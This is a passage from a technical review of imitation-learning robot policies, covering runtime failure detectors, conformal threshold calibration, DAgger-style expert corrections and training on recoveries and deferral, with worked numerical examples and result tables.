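$$u = \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert^2$$

Since $f$ was trained only on familiar inputs, its error should be larger on unfamiliar ones. Random Expert Distillation uses this error to train an imitation learner, which gets more reward when the error for its current situation and action is small. This reward draws the learner towards what the expert did. A runtime monitor raises an alarm when the same error is large.

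The method fails if $f$ generalises too well, because $f$ then matches $g$ in unfamiliar situations too. It can also fail if $f$ fits its training tasks so closely that any new task looks unfamiliar. *SAFE* (2025) tested the score on simulated tasks outside the detector's training data. The AUROC was 0.82 for the policy $\pi_0$-FAST but 0.47 for OpenVLA, slightly worse than guessing.

#### The training loss of a diffusion policy

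A diffusion policy starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a plan of several actions remains. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy-IIL*, write out the usual training loss. Training adds noise $\epsilon$ to an expert's plan, at a randomly chosen level $n$, and penalises the network $\epsilon_\theta$ for failing to identify the noise:

$$L = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(a^n, o, n) \rVert^2$$

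Here $o$ is the observation and $a^n$ is the noisy plan. A monitor can compute the same loss while the robot works, but it has no expert's plan, so it adds noise to the policy's own plan. A large loss suggests that training included few similar combinations of situation and plan.

An alarm based on the network's loss can miss a wrong plan that resembles the training data, because the same network produces the plan and scores it. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) tested this alarm on two simulated robots closing a box. It caught every failure and wrongly flagged 9% of successes. It did less well on a pushing task with several equally good ways to proceed.

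*EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a related score for policies that refine a plan by climbing a learned "energy" function. Training determines how much the energy should rise at each stage, and the score measures how far the energy departs from that pattern.

#### Inconsistent plans

Suppose a robot plans its next 16 movements, makes 8 of them and then plans again. The last 8 movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one. If the two plans differ a lot over that period, the robot's policy may be behaving erratically.

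Comparing one old plan with one new plan would be misleading, because a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may pick the left once and the right the next time by chance. A score called STAC, which Agia helped to develop, therefore samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance $D_i$ between the two sets. It adds up the distances so far:

$$\eta = \sum_i D_i$$

The empty-instruction gate also compares plans, but for two instructions at the same moment. STAC cannot monitor a policy that plans only one movement at a time, and it tends to miss failures in which the policy is consistently wrong, such as a steady reach towards a missing bottle. It caught 44% of such failures in Agia's tests.

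### Conformal calibration

A score of 400 means little until we know what scores are normal. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from runs in which the policy succeeded. An engineer collects $N$ of these, records the highest score in each run, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

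where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a 5% target, this is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions and nothing distinguishes it from the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. This holds regardless of how the score works or how the scores are distributed.

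A 5% target requires at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the largest score. Xu and colleagues had only 12 to 18 runs for the corresponding step in some of their real-robot tests. With 12 runs, even using the largest score as the threshold guarantees only a rate of 1 in 13, or 7.7%, so their 5% target was not strictly achievable in those tests.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 19 runs, there is a chance of $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%, that all of them score below the 90th percentile for successful runs, which would put the true false-alarm rate above 10%.

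Scores often rise and fall during a task, so many systems use a threshold that changes over time. They use half of the successful runs to compute the average score and usual spread at each moment. With the other half, they measure how far each run's score rises above that average at its worst moment, then apply the conformal rule to these worst deviations. Setting a separate 5% threshold at every step would not give the same guarantee. If 50 steps were independent, 92% of successful runs would trigger at least one alarm. Real steps are correlated, which lowers the figure, but it can still be far above 5%.

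Conformal calibration limits the false-alarm rate on successful runs like those used for calibration, but it doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. With the limit set at 5%, a monitor that scored each run with a random number would satisfy the guarantee yet catch only about 5% of failures.

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a policy succeeds in 98% of 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches 90% of the failures but also raises an alarm on 5% of the successful runs. It raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so the operator might reasonably start to ignore it.

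### FAIL-Detect

FAIL-Detect combines a novelty score with a conformal threshold. It first reduces the latest observations, the planned actions or both to a single score at each step, and any network it uses for this is trained only on successful demonstrations. It then uses successful runs of the policy to set a threshold that changes over time. Xu and colleagues, who developed the system, compared nine scores, including the baselines PCA-KMeans and STAC.

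The researchers used four simulated tasks: putting a square nut on a rod, moving a can, assembling a frame and passing a hammer between two arms. They also had a real two-armed robot fold a towel and clean up a spill. They ran each task in familiar and altered conditions. In the simulations, they raised a camera by 10 cm part-way through. For the real folding task, they crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and for the spill, they replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one.

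They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. A monitor that always or never raised an alarm would get 50%. The best detection score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an engineer would have to choose a detection score before seeing the results.

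In simulation, logpZO ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons, the random-network score in 10, STAC in 9 and PCA-KMeans in 3. Learned scores also raised alarms sooner. On average, the fastest alarms came before a successful run would have finished, while STAC's usually came after. On the nut task, a successful run took about 151 steps, but STAC's average alarm came at step 352. A changing threshold moved this up to step 119. STAC also took 1.45 seconds per step to compute, compared with 0.04 for logpZO, so the researchers left STAC out of the real-robot tests.

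On the real robot, thresholds calibrated in familiar conditions sometimes triggered alarms in nearly every successful run under altered conditions. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Thresholds based on successful runs in the altered conditions worked better, but engineers can collect such runs only for changes they foresee.

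Other groups have since found logpZO less accurate. It averaged 69% balanced accuracy over five tasks in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, by Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025). In *SAFE*, its AUROC was only 0.53 for OpenVLA on tasks the detector had not seen. The best score to use seems to depend a lot on the robot and the task.

### Newer detectors

#### A comparison on surgical robots

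In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested several failure-detection scores on 20 kinds of failure, such as dropping a needle or having blood cover the camera. Their own score uses a network that learns from successful demonstrations what the camera should show a few steps later, given recent images and the commands sent to the robot. The score rises when the actual view is improbable under the network's predictions.

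The evaluation included 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. The thresholds for each task came from 19 other successful runs. The image-based results below come from a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Score | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Change in view, given the robot's commands | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Change in view, ignoring the commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Density of the current observation (logpZO) | 61.9% | 2.5% |
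| Error against a random network | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Spread of sampled plans | 29.4% | 0.0% |
| A vision-language model asked to spot failures | 17.8% | 16.2% |

Nearly all the scores kept false alarms below 5%, but the share of failures they caught ranged from less than a third to almost all. We would expect this variation from a method that controls only false alarms. The new score did worse with a fixed camera than with the wrist camera, catching only 46% of failures, about the same as logpZO.

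The researchers caused 230 of the failures themselves, for example by opening the gripper. With the wrist camera, the new score caught 98.7% of these staged failures but 87.8% of the 90 that arose naturally. Tests that rely on staged failures may therefore overstate how well a detector would work in use.

#### Detectors for VLA policies

A VLA policy can attempt many tasks, so a detector that treats every unfamiliar task as a failure would make it much less useful. *SAFE* instead learns from both successes and failures. It trains a small network, similar to the probes used on language models, to predict from the policy's internal activations whether a run will fail. On unseen tasks, the better version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best distance score. This gain is modest given that SAFE requires collecting failures, and for one policy a simple distance score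 did slightly better.

*FailureSpot* (2026) aims to identify when a failure begins, and sets its threshold from successful runs on familiar tasks. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) found that such thresholds become unreliable when conditions change. They trained and calibrated the *SAFE* detector on data that also included runs with extra objects or reworded instructions.

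On a real robot running $\pi_0$, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. However, a rule that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. For $\pi_0$-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, above the rule's 0.77. Always predicting failure is useless in practice, since the robot would never do anything, but the rule's scores show that F1 can be high even when a detector can't tell good runs from bad ones.

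### Where novelty and danger differ

A detector that perfectly identifies unfamiliar situations can still mispredict failure, because a policy can fail in familiar situations and succeed in unfamiliar ones. In FAIL-Detect's frame-assembly task, one policy succeeded in 77% of runs with the usual camera position and 53% after the camera moved. Suppose a perfect novelty detector monitored 1,000 runs of each kind and flagged exactly the runs with a moved camera. It would catch 470 of the 700 failures (67%) but also flag 530 of the 1,300 successes (41%), giving it a balanced accuracy of 63% at predicting failure.

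Agia's box-closing experiment shows how common false alarms can be. When he changed the size of the box, the policy still closed it in 41% of runs. Three scores based on image or feature similarity flagged all these successes. STAC flagged about 7% of them and still caught 99% of the failures, because it responds to erratic plans instead of unfamiliar boxes. An operator who relied on the similarity scores would often be called in when the policy would have succeeded without help.

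Missed failures are harder to notice than false alarms because nothing draws attention to them. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, the camera froze and kept sending an image it had already captured, so the image was familiar. Out of ten such failures, the density score detected one, and the random-network, disagreement and plan-spread scores detected none. The score based on changes in the view detected nine when it took the robot's commands into account, but only two when it ignored them. The commands matter because a still image suggests a fault only if the robot is supposed to be moving. Huang and colleagues note that a separate check for repeated frames might be enough for this fault.

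Sometimes the recorded data don't include the information that would reveal a danger. For example, a healthy patient can have the same ECG as a patient whose symptoms would lead a doctor to order an invasive test. A novelty score computed from the ECG alone cannot distinguish the two patients.

Selection can also make dangerous cases look familiar. In the earlier example of 200 hard cases, the dataset kept all 80 completions but only 6 of the 120 deferrals. If the two groups look alike in the recorded data, the detector will learn from the completions to treat such cases as normal, and it will raise no alarm even though the expert usually deferred in them. Adding more successful demonstrations of hard cases would make an alarm even less likely.

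### Adding estimates of risk and progress

A detector can use other signals alongside novelty. Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only if the random-network score marks the observation as unfamiliar and the policy's sampled plans are also widely scattered. An unfamiliar towel should not trigger an alarm if the sampled plans for folding it are still similar. In their five tasks, the combination had a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 67% for the novelty score alone and 74% for the plan score alone.

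Detection accuracy depends heavily on how the signals are combined. Requiring both signals caught 91% of failures and did not flag 65% of successes, while accepting either caught every failure but did not flag only 5% of successes. These results used a separate threshold at each step, which gives no guarantee for the whole run. With a conformal threshold that changes over time, requiring both caught 72% of failures and did not flag 84% of successes.

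If two signals each have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, raising an alarm only when both fire keeps the combined rate within 5%, while raising one when either fires can increase it to 10%. Using either signal can still be better when the two detect different kinds of failure. Agia paired STAC with a vision-language model that watches a video of the run and judges whether the robot is making progress. On failures in which the robot mostly behaved consistently but made no progress, the pair caught 93%, compared with 44% for STAC alone. The pair also wrongly flagged more of the successful runs, by 7 percentage points.

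When a real robot had to push a chair under a table, the pair caught all 10 failures and wrongly flagged one of 10 successes. With so few failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%. The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which may be acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to hit something. Huang and colleagues' poor results with a different vision-language model suggest this kind of monitor does not work equally well everywhere.

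Other systems estimate the chance of success directly. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) describes a predictor that stops a run when the estimated chance of failure becomes too high for that stage of the task. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses the first image and the instruction to predict what kind of novelty is present, then combines this with features of the robot's actions and the policy's internal state to predict failure. Its weights come from the outcomes of past runs, so it can learn which kinds of novelty are usually harmless.

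This solves part of the problem, but it requires failed runs, and the novelty scores were meant to remove that requirement. The outcomes also record only whether the policy completed its task. If a robot puts the bottle in the basket after narrowly missing someone's hand, the run counts as a success. A predictor trained on that label learns to rate the situation as safe, even if every human operator would have stopped.

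## Expert corrections in the situations the learner reaches

A monitor can stop a policy that is in trouble, but it can't teach the policy what to do next. To do that, engineers let the policy run, collect an expert's responses to the situations it reaches, and retrain it on those responses. This can fill gaps in the demonstrations that nobody anticipated. It won't teach the policy to defer, though, unless the training data preserve the moments when the expert thought the policy should no longer be in control.

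### DAgger

The standard method is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross and colleagues introduced to deal with accumulating errors. It has five steps:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new policy on the whole set.
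5. Repeat from step 2 several times, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the policy drops the bottle in step 2, the expert's answers show how to pick it up. The expert can also control some of the steps in early rounds, because a poor first policy may otherwise spend its time in situations a better one would never reach.

DAgger's guarantee replaces the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning with

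$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\epsilon + \text{constant}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the learned policies reach, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the earlier example of a 100-step task with an error rate of 0.001, the bound on the extra cost for behaviour cloning was 10. With the same error rate and an expert who can correct any mistake at an extra cost of 3, $uT\epsilon$ is 0.3. If a mistake is irreversible, such as breaking a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is then no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

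The expert's time also matters. Li and Zhang assume that answering a question about one situation takes the expert $C$ times as long as recording one step of an ordinary demonstration. Under their guarantee, asking questions is better when $C$ is well below $R/u$, where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. With $R = 100$ and $u = 3$, that means well below 33. They tested a version of DAgger in which the expert labels one situation per run. On several of the four simulated robots they used, it matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels. The experts were trained networks, so the tests didn't show whether human experts would tire of answering.

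DAgger collects expert answers only for situations that come up during training. If one job in 1,000 starts with an empty table, there is a 61% chance that 500 training runs will include none. The chance may be higher in practice, because whoever sets up the runs will probably put the bottle on the table each time. When an empty table does come up, DAgger has an advantage over a success filter because it collects the expert's answer instead of deleting the run. But the expert can answer "call a supervisor" only if someone has added that option.

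### Who decides when the expert steps in

People find it hard to provide the action labels DAgger needs while a robot is moving. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem for driving. If the learner has full control, the expert's steering has no effect on the car, so the expert can't judge whether it was right. If control switches randomly between the two, the car seems to respond late, and the expert may overcorrect.

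In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the expert watches the learner drive, takes over when the car seems unsafe, steers it back to safety and then returns control. The method adds only the expert's actions during these takeovers to the data.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behaviour cloning on a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres. Each method started from a policy trained on 10,000 expert actions and added roughly 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, policies trained with HG-DAgger learned more quickly to avoid collisions and stay on the road than those trained with the other two methods. DAgger's performance became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. They suspect that the driver's labels got worse as the car felt less responsive.

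Other methods let the robot decide when to call the expert. SafeDAgger calls the expert when it predicts that the learner's action will differ substantially from the expert's. EnsembleDAgger uses disagreement within an ensemble, one of the novelty scores described earlier. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) adds an estimate of risk, so the robot calls the expert if the situation is unfamiliar or the policy seems unlikely to complete the task from there. It adjusts the novelty and risk thresholds to fit a budget for the expert's time.

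A human gate requires someone to watch constantly and react quickly, so Kelly and colleagues advise against HG-DAgger where people can't spot danger in time. A robot gate frees the expert to do other work, but somebody has to choose its thresholds, and it will miss any danger that its scores don't reflect. Unlike the robot gate, the human gate also provides a record of when a person thought the robot needed help.

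### What the moment of takeover reveals

HG-DAgger discards the learner's own steps, including those just before a takeover. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, use them as well. Their method, EIL, learns a score $Q(s,a)$ that is higher for worse actions, along with a threshold $B$ for what the expert will tolerate. Each run provides up to three kinds of constraint:

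| Part of the run | What the expert's behaviour suggests | Constraint on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The learner drives and nobody intervenes | The action was good enough | $Q(s,a) \le B$ |
| The last steps before a takeover | The action was not good enough | $Q(s,a) > B$ |
| The expert drives | The expert's action $a$ was better than any alternative $a'$ | $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$ |

The policy then picks the action with the lowest score.

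Suppose a small car is learning to drive down a corridor, and the expert's demonstrations all stay within 20 cm of the centre line, so they don't show whether being 50 cm off-centre is acceptable. The learner then drives while the expert watches. In one run, it wanders 50 cm from the centre and comes back without the expert stepping in. In another, it drifts out to 90 cm, and the expert takes over. This expert's limit is probably somewhere between 50 and 90 cm, and further runs would narrow the range. A stricter expert could have given identical demonstrations but would have taken over at 40 cm, so we can tell the two experts apart only by when they take over.

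Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a physical one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn. With behaviour cloning, the car still collided after 24 demonstrations. HG-DAgger needed 223 steps of expert control before the car reliably avoided collisions, and EIL needed 311. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved, while EIL's steering was 38% less jerky and close to the human driver's. This is probably because HG-DAgger learned mostly from emergency swerves, whereas EIL also learned from the smooth driving that the expert did not correct.

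They also give a small example in which learning only from recoveries fails completely. The learner can turn left into a bad state or right into a good one. Whenever it turns left, the expert takes over and shows how to get out. A policy that always turns left and then copies the expert's exit fits the takeover data perfectly, but the expert has to keep rescuing it. Training on the takeover data alone doesn't teach the policy to avoid the bad state, so adding ordinary demonstrations of turning right would help.

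#### Reaction delay and inattention

An expert takes over slightly later than they decide to. Suppose the expert decides to act when the car is 70 cm from the centre and drifting outward at 50 cm per second, but needs 0.4 seconds to react. The takeover then happens at 90 cm. If EIL treated every step before the takeover as acceptable, it would set the limit 20 cm too far out.

EIL therefore marks the last few steps before each takeover as bad. In the driving tests it marked 15 steps, or about 3 metres, mainly because the car planned that far ahead. The expert's reaction time was much shorter. Marking too many steps would label good driving as bad, and the right number depends on the robot and the person.

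Inattention is harder to correct for, because if the car drifts to a metre from the centre and returns by itself while the expert is looking elsewhere, EIL counts the drift as acceptable. Spencer and colleagues simulated experts with different levels of tolerance and found that a very passive expert gave the learner too little correction to learn from. An expert who intervened too readily also slowed learning, because the car never reached a useful variety of situations. In a racing game with an expert whose judgements were inconsistent, both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first but then stopped improving.

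Long sessions make lapses more likely. Zhang and colleagues reduce the work by building a program from a single human demonstration. The program does most of the demonstrating and correcting, and a person steps in only when the task is about to fail. This cut the human effort of operating the robot by a factor of nine or ten, with similar final performance. However, the program takes over partly at random, so only the timing of the few human takeovers indicates what a person would tolerate.

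A person may also take over because of something the robot can't detect, such as footsteps behind a door. EIL would then mark an ordinary-looking stretch of corridor as bad. Kelly and colleagues allow for this in their notation by giving the expert the full state and the learner only an observation of it, but neither method identifies why the person took over.

### Teaching a robot to try again

When people take over from a robot, they usually push the task forward from wherever it has got to. In *RaC*, Hu and colleagues asked operators to go backwards first. Their collection procedure has two rules:

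- The operator first returns the robot to a familiar state, then completes the current part of the task from there.
- The run ends as soon as the intervention is over, even if later parts of the task remain.

To help operators follow the first rule, a display showed where the grippers had spent most of their time in the original demonstrations. The second rule avoids collecting data on later steps from positions the policy would not have reached by itself.

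The argument for going backwards is that returning to a familiar state is often easier to learn than finishing the task from an unfamiliar one. For example, a shirt can lie on the table in many acceptable ways, but it has to go onto the hanger in one particular way. If a policy succeeds in half its attempts and can reset itself after 80% of its failures, allowing up to three attempts raises its success rate from 50% to 78%.

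Hu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to hang a shirt, seal the lid of a food container and pack a burger into a takeaway box. They also used a simulated assembly task. They alternated between collecting interventions and retraining, for 6 to 10 rounds on the real tasks. With 5 hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system had reached 75% on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at about 89 hours of data.

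That comparison involves different robots and policies, so it can't establish how much of the saving comes from the two rules. A comparison on the same robot is more informative. In it, *RaC* matched the performance of ordinary shirt-hanging demonstrations with at most half as much data, and it also outperformed HG-DAgger. In simulation, operators' interventions under *RaC* contained one to two frames of correction for every frame of recovery. Without the first rule, they contained three to ten, so operators rarely showed a full recovery unless asked to.

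Policies that made more recovery attempts also succeeded more often. However, the policies from later rounds had more training data of every kind, which weakens the evidence that the recovery attempts caused the success. The result also doesn't show that the policies would stop on their own when they couldn't recover, because people ended each test run once the robot had reached such a failure.

### Aiming new demonstrations at observed failures

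Running the policy also shows which demonstrations are worth collecting. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026) built a small control arm that moves in step with the robot, so the operator can take over at any moment without first lining the two up. They compared two ways of doubling the number of recordings, adding either complete demonstrations or short clips recorded during takeovers. The simulated tasks started with 20 demonstrations and the real ones with 25.

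| Task | Success before | After more full demonstrations | After corrective clips | Collection time, full / clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can (simulated) | 52% | 64% | 72% | 502 s / 190 s |
| Fitting a square nut (simulated) | 26% | 46% | 56% | 714 s / 313 s |
| Sorting cubes (real) | 24% | 40% | 64% | 1,233 s / 253 s |
| Putting a disc on a pole (real) | 54% | 60% | 86% | 474 s / 227 s |

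Each rate comes from 50 runs, so the differences between clips and full demonstrations could be due to chance in simulation, but probably are not in the real-world tests. On the cube-sorting task, clips recorded with a virtual-reality (VR) controller reached 62%, nearly as high as clips recorded with the new arm, so most of the gain came from correcting failures, whichever device was used. The new arm mattered more on the disc task, where VR clips reached 74%.

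Some of the failures surprised the researchers. The disc fits over the pole with only 2 mm to spare, but the policy usually managed that step and had more trouble picking the disc up. The disc slipped out unless the gripper closed below its widest point. Someone planning extra demonstrations in advance might have used them all to show how to fit the disc over the pole, where the policy needed less help.

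Yan and colleagues also warn that their policy cannot handle several different ways of doing a task, so corrections should refine what it already does. Their advice would exclude improvised corrections, such as an operator looking on a shelf after finding the table empty, because these introduce a new way of doing the task.

Khanal, A V and Rana (2026), in *DISEIL*, choose more deliberately which failures to correct. They run the policy from many starting positions and note when each failure begins. Software then groups the failures by the object's position and orientation, its distance from the hand, and how far into the run the failure began. The system picks one of the largest groups, favouring severe failures and those unlike any already corrected. A language model writes a request for a demonstration from a suitable starting position, and fixed rules check that the position is feasible.

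The table shows success rates after 20 extra demonstrations on four of the ten combinations of task and input. Diff-DAgger, another robot-gated method, calls the expert when a diffusion policy's training loss is high.

| Task and input | Before | SafeDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger | DISEIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid, exact positions | 48.9% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 86.8% | not applicable | 92.4% |
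| Pushing a block, exact positions | 46.2% | 82.0% | 85.9% | 83.2% | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Wiping a surface, images | 45.2% | 69.6% | 84.4% | 69.2% | 88.6% | 92.3% |
| Opening a door, images | 43.1% | 82.4% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 88.6% |

DISEIL had the highest average in all ten combinations, with one tie, and led the best alternative by an average of 2.8 percentage points. In the three combinations tested with other budgets, its lead was about 9 points with 10 demonstrations and under 3 with 20 or 40, so choosing carefully matters most when demonstrations are scarce. The results do not show that adding risk to novelty helps in general, since *ThriftyDAgger* did slightly better than EnsembleDAgger on the grid but far worse at wiping from images.

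All the tasks were simulated, and only the grid task used a human expert. The grouping also relied on exact object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate. Khanal and colleagues point out that the system doesn't track what the demonstrations already cover, so it can't distinguish between a behaviour that is missing from the demonstrations and one that the policy hasn't learned from them.

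DISEIL would probably not find the empty-table case, because its practice runs start from the task's normal range of positions and its rules reject any starting position from which the task is not feasible. This makes sense if the goal is a higher success rate, but it excludes situations where the right demonstration would be to stop.

### Whether corrections teach deferral

A takeover corrects the learner and also indicates that it should no longer have been in control. HG-DAgger and *RaC* train on the expert's movements after the takeover and leave out the learner's steps before it. The data therefore show what to do after a takeover but contain no action for requesting one, so $k_d$ in the earlier notation is still zero. *RaC*'s second rule doesn't change this, because it ends the recording without recording the robot at rest.

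Expert corrections can make the policy less likely to defer. If the policy has an option to ask for help that the demonstrations never use, each correction lowers the probability of that option, as any demonstration without a deferral does. Each correction also makes the situation look familiar to a novelty detector trained on the enlarged dataset. These effects are harmless if the policy has learned to recover, but harmful if it has learned to make confident attempts that still fail.

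EIL retains more of the information, and Spencer and colleagues prove that it can learn to stay within the expert's limits even if the only feedback is when someone pressed an emergency stop. But its policy always takes the action with the lowest score, even if every available action is above the threshold $B$. An engineer could add a rule that stops the car in that case, though the driving experiments did not test one.

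Kelly and colleagues came closer to a rule for when to hand over control. They recorded how much an ensemble of policies disagreed at each human takeover. They set a threshold by averaging the last quarter of those values, because the later takeovers involved policies more like the final one. In the experiments they used the threshold only to assess the trained policy, but they suggest that it could later trigger a switch to a more cautious controller. Because the threshold is an average, some of the takeovers used to set it happened at lower disagreement, and in those cases the switch would come too late.

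Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, train an explicit model of when a person will take over. It assumes that people intervene when their own action would be considerably better than what they expect the robot to do. If the person would take action $a$, the probability of a takeover is

$$\Phi\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\bigl[\ln \pi_h(a\mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a'\mid s)\bigr] - c\Bigr)$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the person's policy, $\hat\pi$ is what the person expects the robot to do, $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose the person would choose $a$ with probability 0.8 but expects the robot to do something they would choose only 10% of the time. With $c = 1$, the chance of a takeover is 86%. If they instead expect the robot to do $a$, the chance is 16%. Raising $c$ to 3 reduces the 86% to 18%, so when the controls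 are awkward, an absence of takeovers is much weaker evidence that the person approves of what they expect the robot to do.

The method trains the robot's policy and the model of the person's expectations together, using steps both with and without takeovers. After 15 runs on each of four simulated tasks, it did at least as well as the five alternatives. The simulated people intervened according to the formula the method assumes, which favours it, but Korkmaz and Bıyık also ran a study with human participants. Zhang and colleagues object that training the model takes too much intervention data to be practical.

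After training, Korkmaz and Bıyık discard the model of the person's expectations and keep only the policy, so the robot can no longer compute the chance that a person would have stepped in. If the model were kept, the robot could use that chance to decide when to ask for help, but it would need recalibrating. The takeovers in training came from someone who was already watching an earlier policy, while in use the robot may have to interrupt someone who is busy elsewhere. The model would also not indicate what should happen after the hand-over. An operator who takes over at the empty table might search the shelf or call a supervisor, and the model would predict the same takeover in both cases.

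## Training on examples of stopping, recovering and abstaining

Expert corrections cover only the situations that a policy reaches during training. The alternative is to create hard cases on purpose, such as by setting up a failed attempt and demonstrating the repair, or by writing "I don't know" as the answer to a question the model gets wrong. Jang and colleagues did this for robots when they added samples of an arm holding still. People have to choose which hard cases to include, so it matters whether the learner also does the right thing in other cases. It also matters whether it starts to defer too often.

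### Disturbing the expert

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) collects examples of recovery by adding random noise to the expert's commands during a demonstration. The robot carries out the noisy command, but training uses the command the expert intended. If the noise pushes the gripper 2 cm to the left of the bottle, the expert's next recorded command moves it back to the right.

The noise should resemble the errors that the trained policy will make, which nobody knows before training it. DART therefore works in rounds. It collects some demonstrations, trains a policy, and measures how the policy's actions differ from the expert's. The next round uses noise with the covariance

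$$\Sigma_{\text{next}} = \frac{\alpha}{T\,\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the measured covariance of the policy's errors, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha$ is a guess at the final policy's total squared error over a run. Suppose the errors have a variance of 0.03 sideways and 0.01 forwards. With $T = 100$ and $\alpha = 8$, the new variances are 0.06 and 0.02. They keep the three-to-one ratio and add up to $\alpha/T$, or 0.08.

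DART matched DAgger's performance on simulated walking robots. On the most complex robot, a humanoid, DART's noise reduced the reward earned during data collection by only 5%, while DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the expert. When four people taught a real robot to reach an object in a cluttered space, policies trained with DART did 62% better on average than those trained with behaviour cloning.

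DART reduces drift but does not fill gaps in the demonstrations. Laskey and colleagues point out that adding noise doesn't help if the policy can represent the expert's behaviour perfectly and has enough data. They also assume that the noise doesn't change what the expert intends to do, which may not be true of human experts.

### Staging failures

Larger failures have to be set up by hand, which is slow on a robot because the operator also has to steer the arm through the repair and reset everything. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people do most of the repairs with their own hands while wearing cameras on their head and wrists. They collected about 517 usable recoveries per hour this way, compared with 49 by remote control. Each recording starts after the mistake, so the policy doesn't learn to make it.

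A hand and a gripper move differently, so the robot shouldn't copy the hand's movements directly. Instead, the system summarises the next part of each repair in four numbers, which describe the movement's size and how it unfolds over time, but not its direction. The robot learns direction and contact from a smaller set of recoveries recorded on the robot itself.

A separate gate controls when this information affects the robot's movements:

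$$\tilde H = H + p\,\bigl(H\odot\Gamma(c) + B(c)\bigr)$$

$H$ is the list of features from which the policy computes its movements, $c$ is the four predicted numbers, and $\Gamma$ and $B$ are learned functions that turn $c$ into adjustments to $H$. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate's output $p$ is the estimated probability that the robot needs to recover. If $p$ is 0, the features don't change. To train the gate, an annotator marks the moment in each recovery when the repair ends and the ordinary task resumes. All steps from successful demonstrations count as not needing recovery.

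Ge and colleagues tested four tabletop tasks on real robots: inserting a brush into a tube, sweeping up rubbish, placing a disc in a groove and stacking cubes. Each figure below comes from 80 runs.

| Training data for each task | Success from a normal start | Success from a failed state |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| The same, plus 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes, 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
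| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| The same, plus 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries, 300 human recoveries | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data, with the four-number summary and gate | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The table comes close to making the comparison that *LEAF* lacks, between equal amounts of data with and without recoveries. When robot recoveries were already present, adding 300 human recoveries improved the rate from a failed state by only 6 points more than adding 300 human successes, which could be chance. The jump from 0% to 52.5% is far too large to be chance. The policy that reached 52.5% had twice as many robot recordings, but extra data alone probably doesn't explain the jump, since adding 300 human successes left the rate at 0%.

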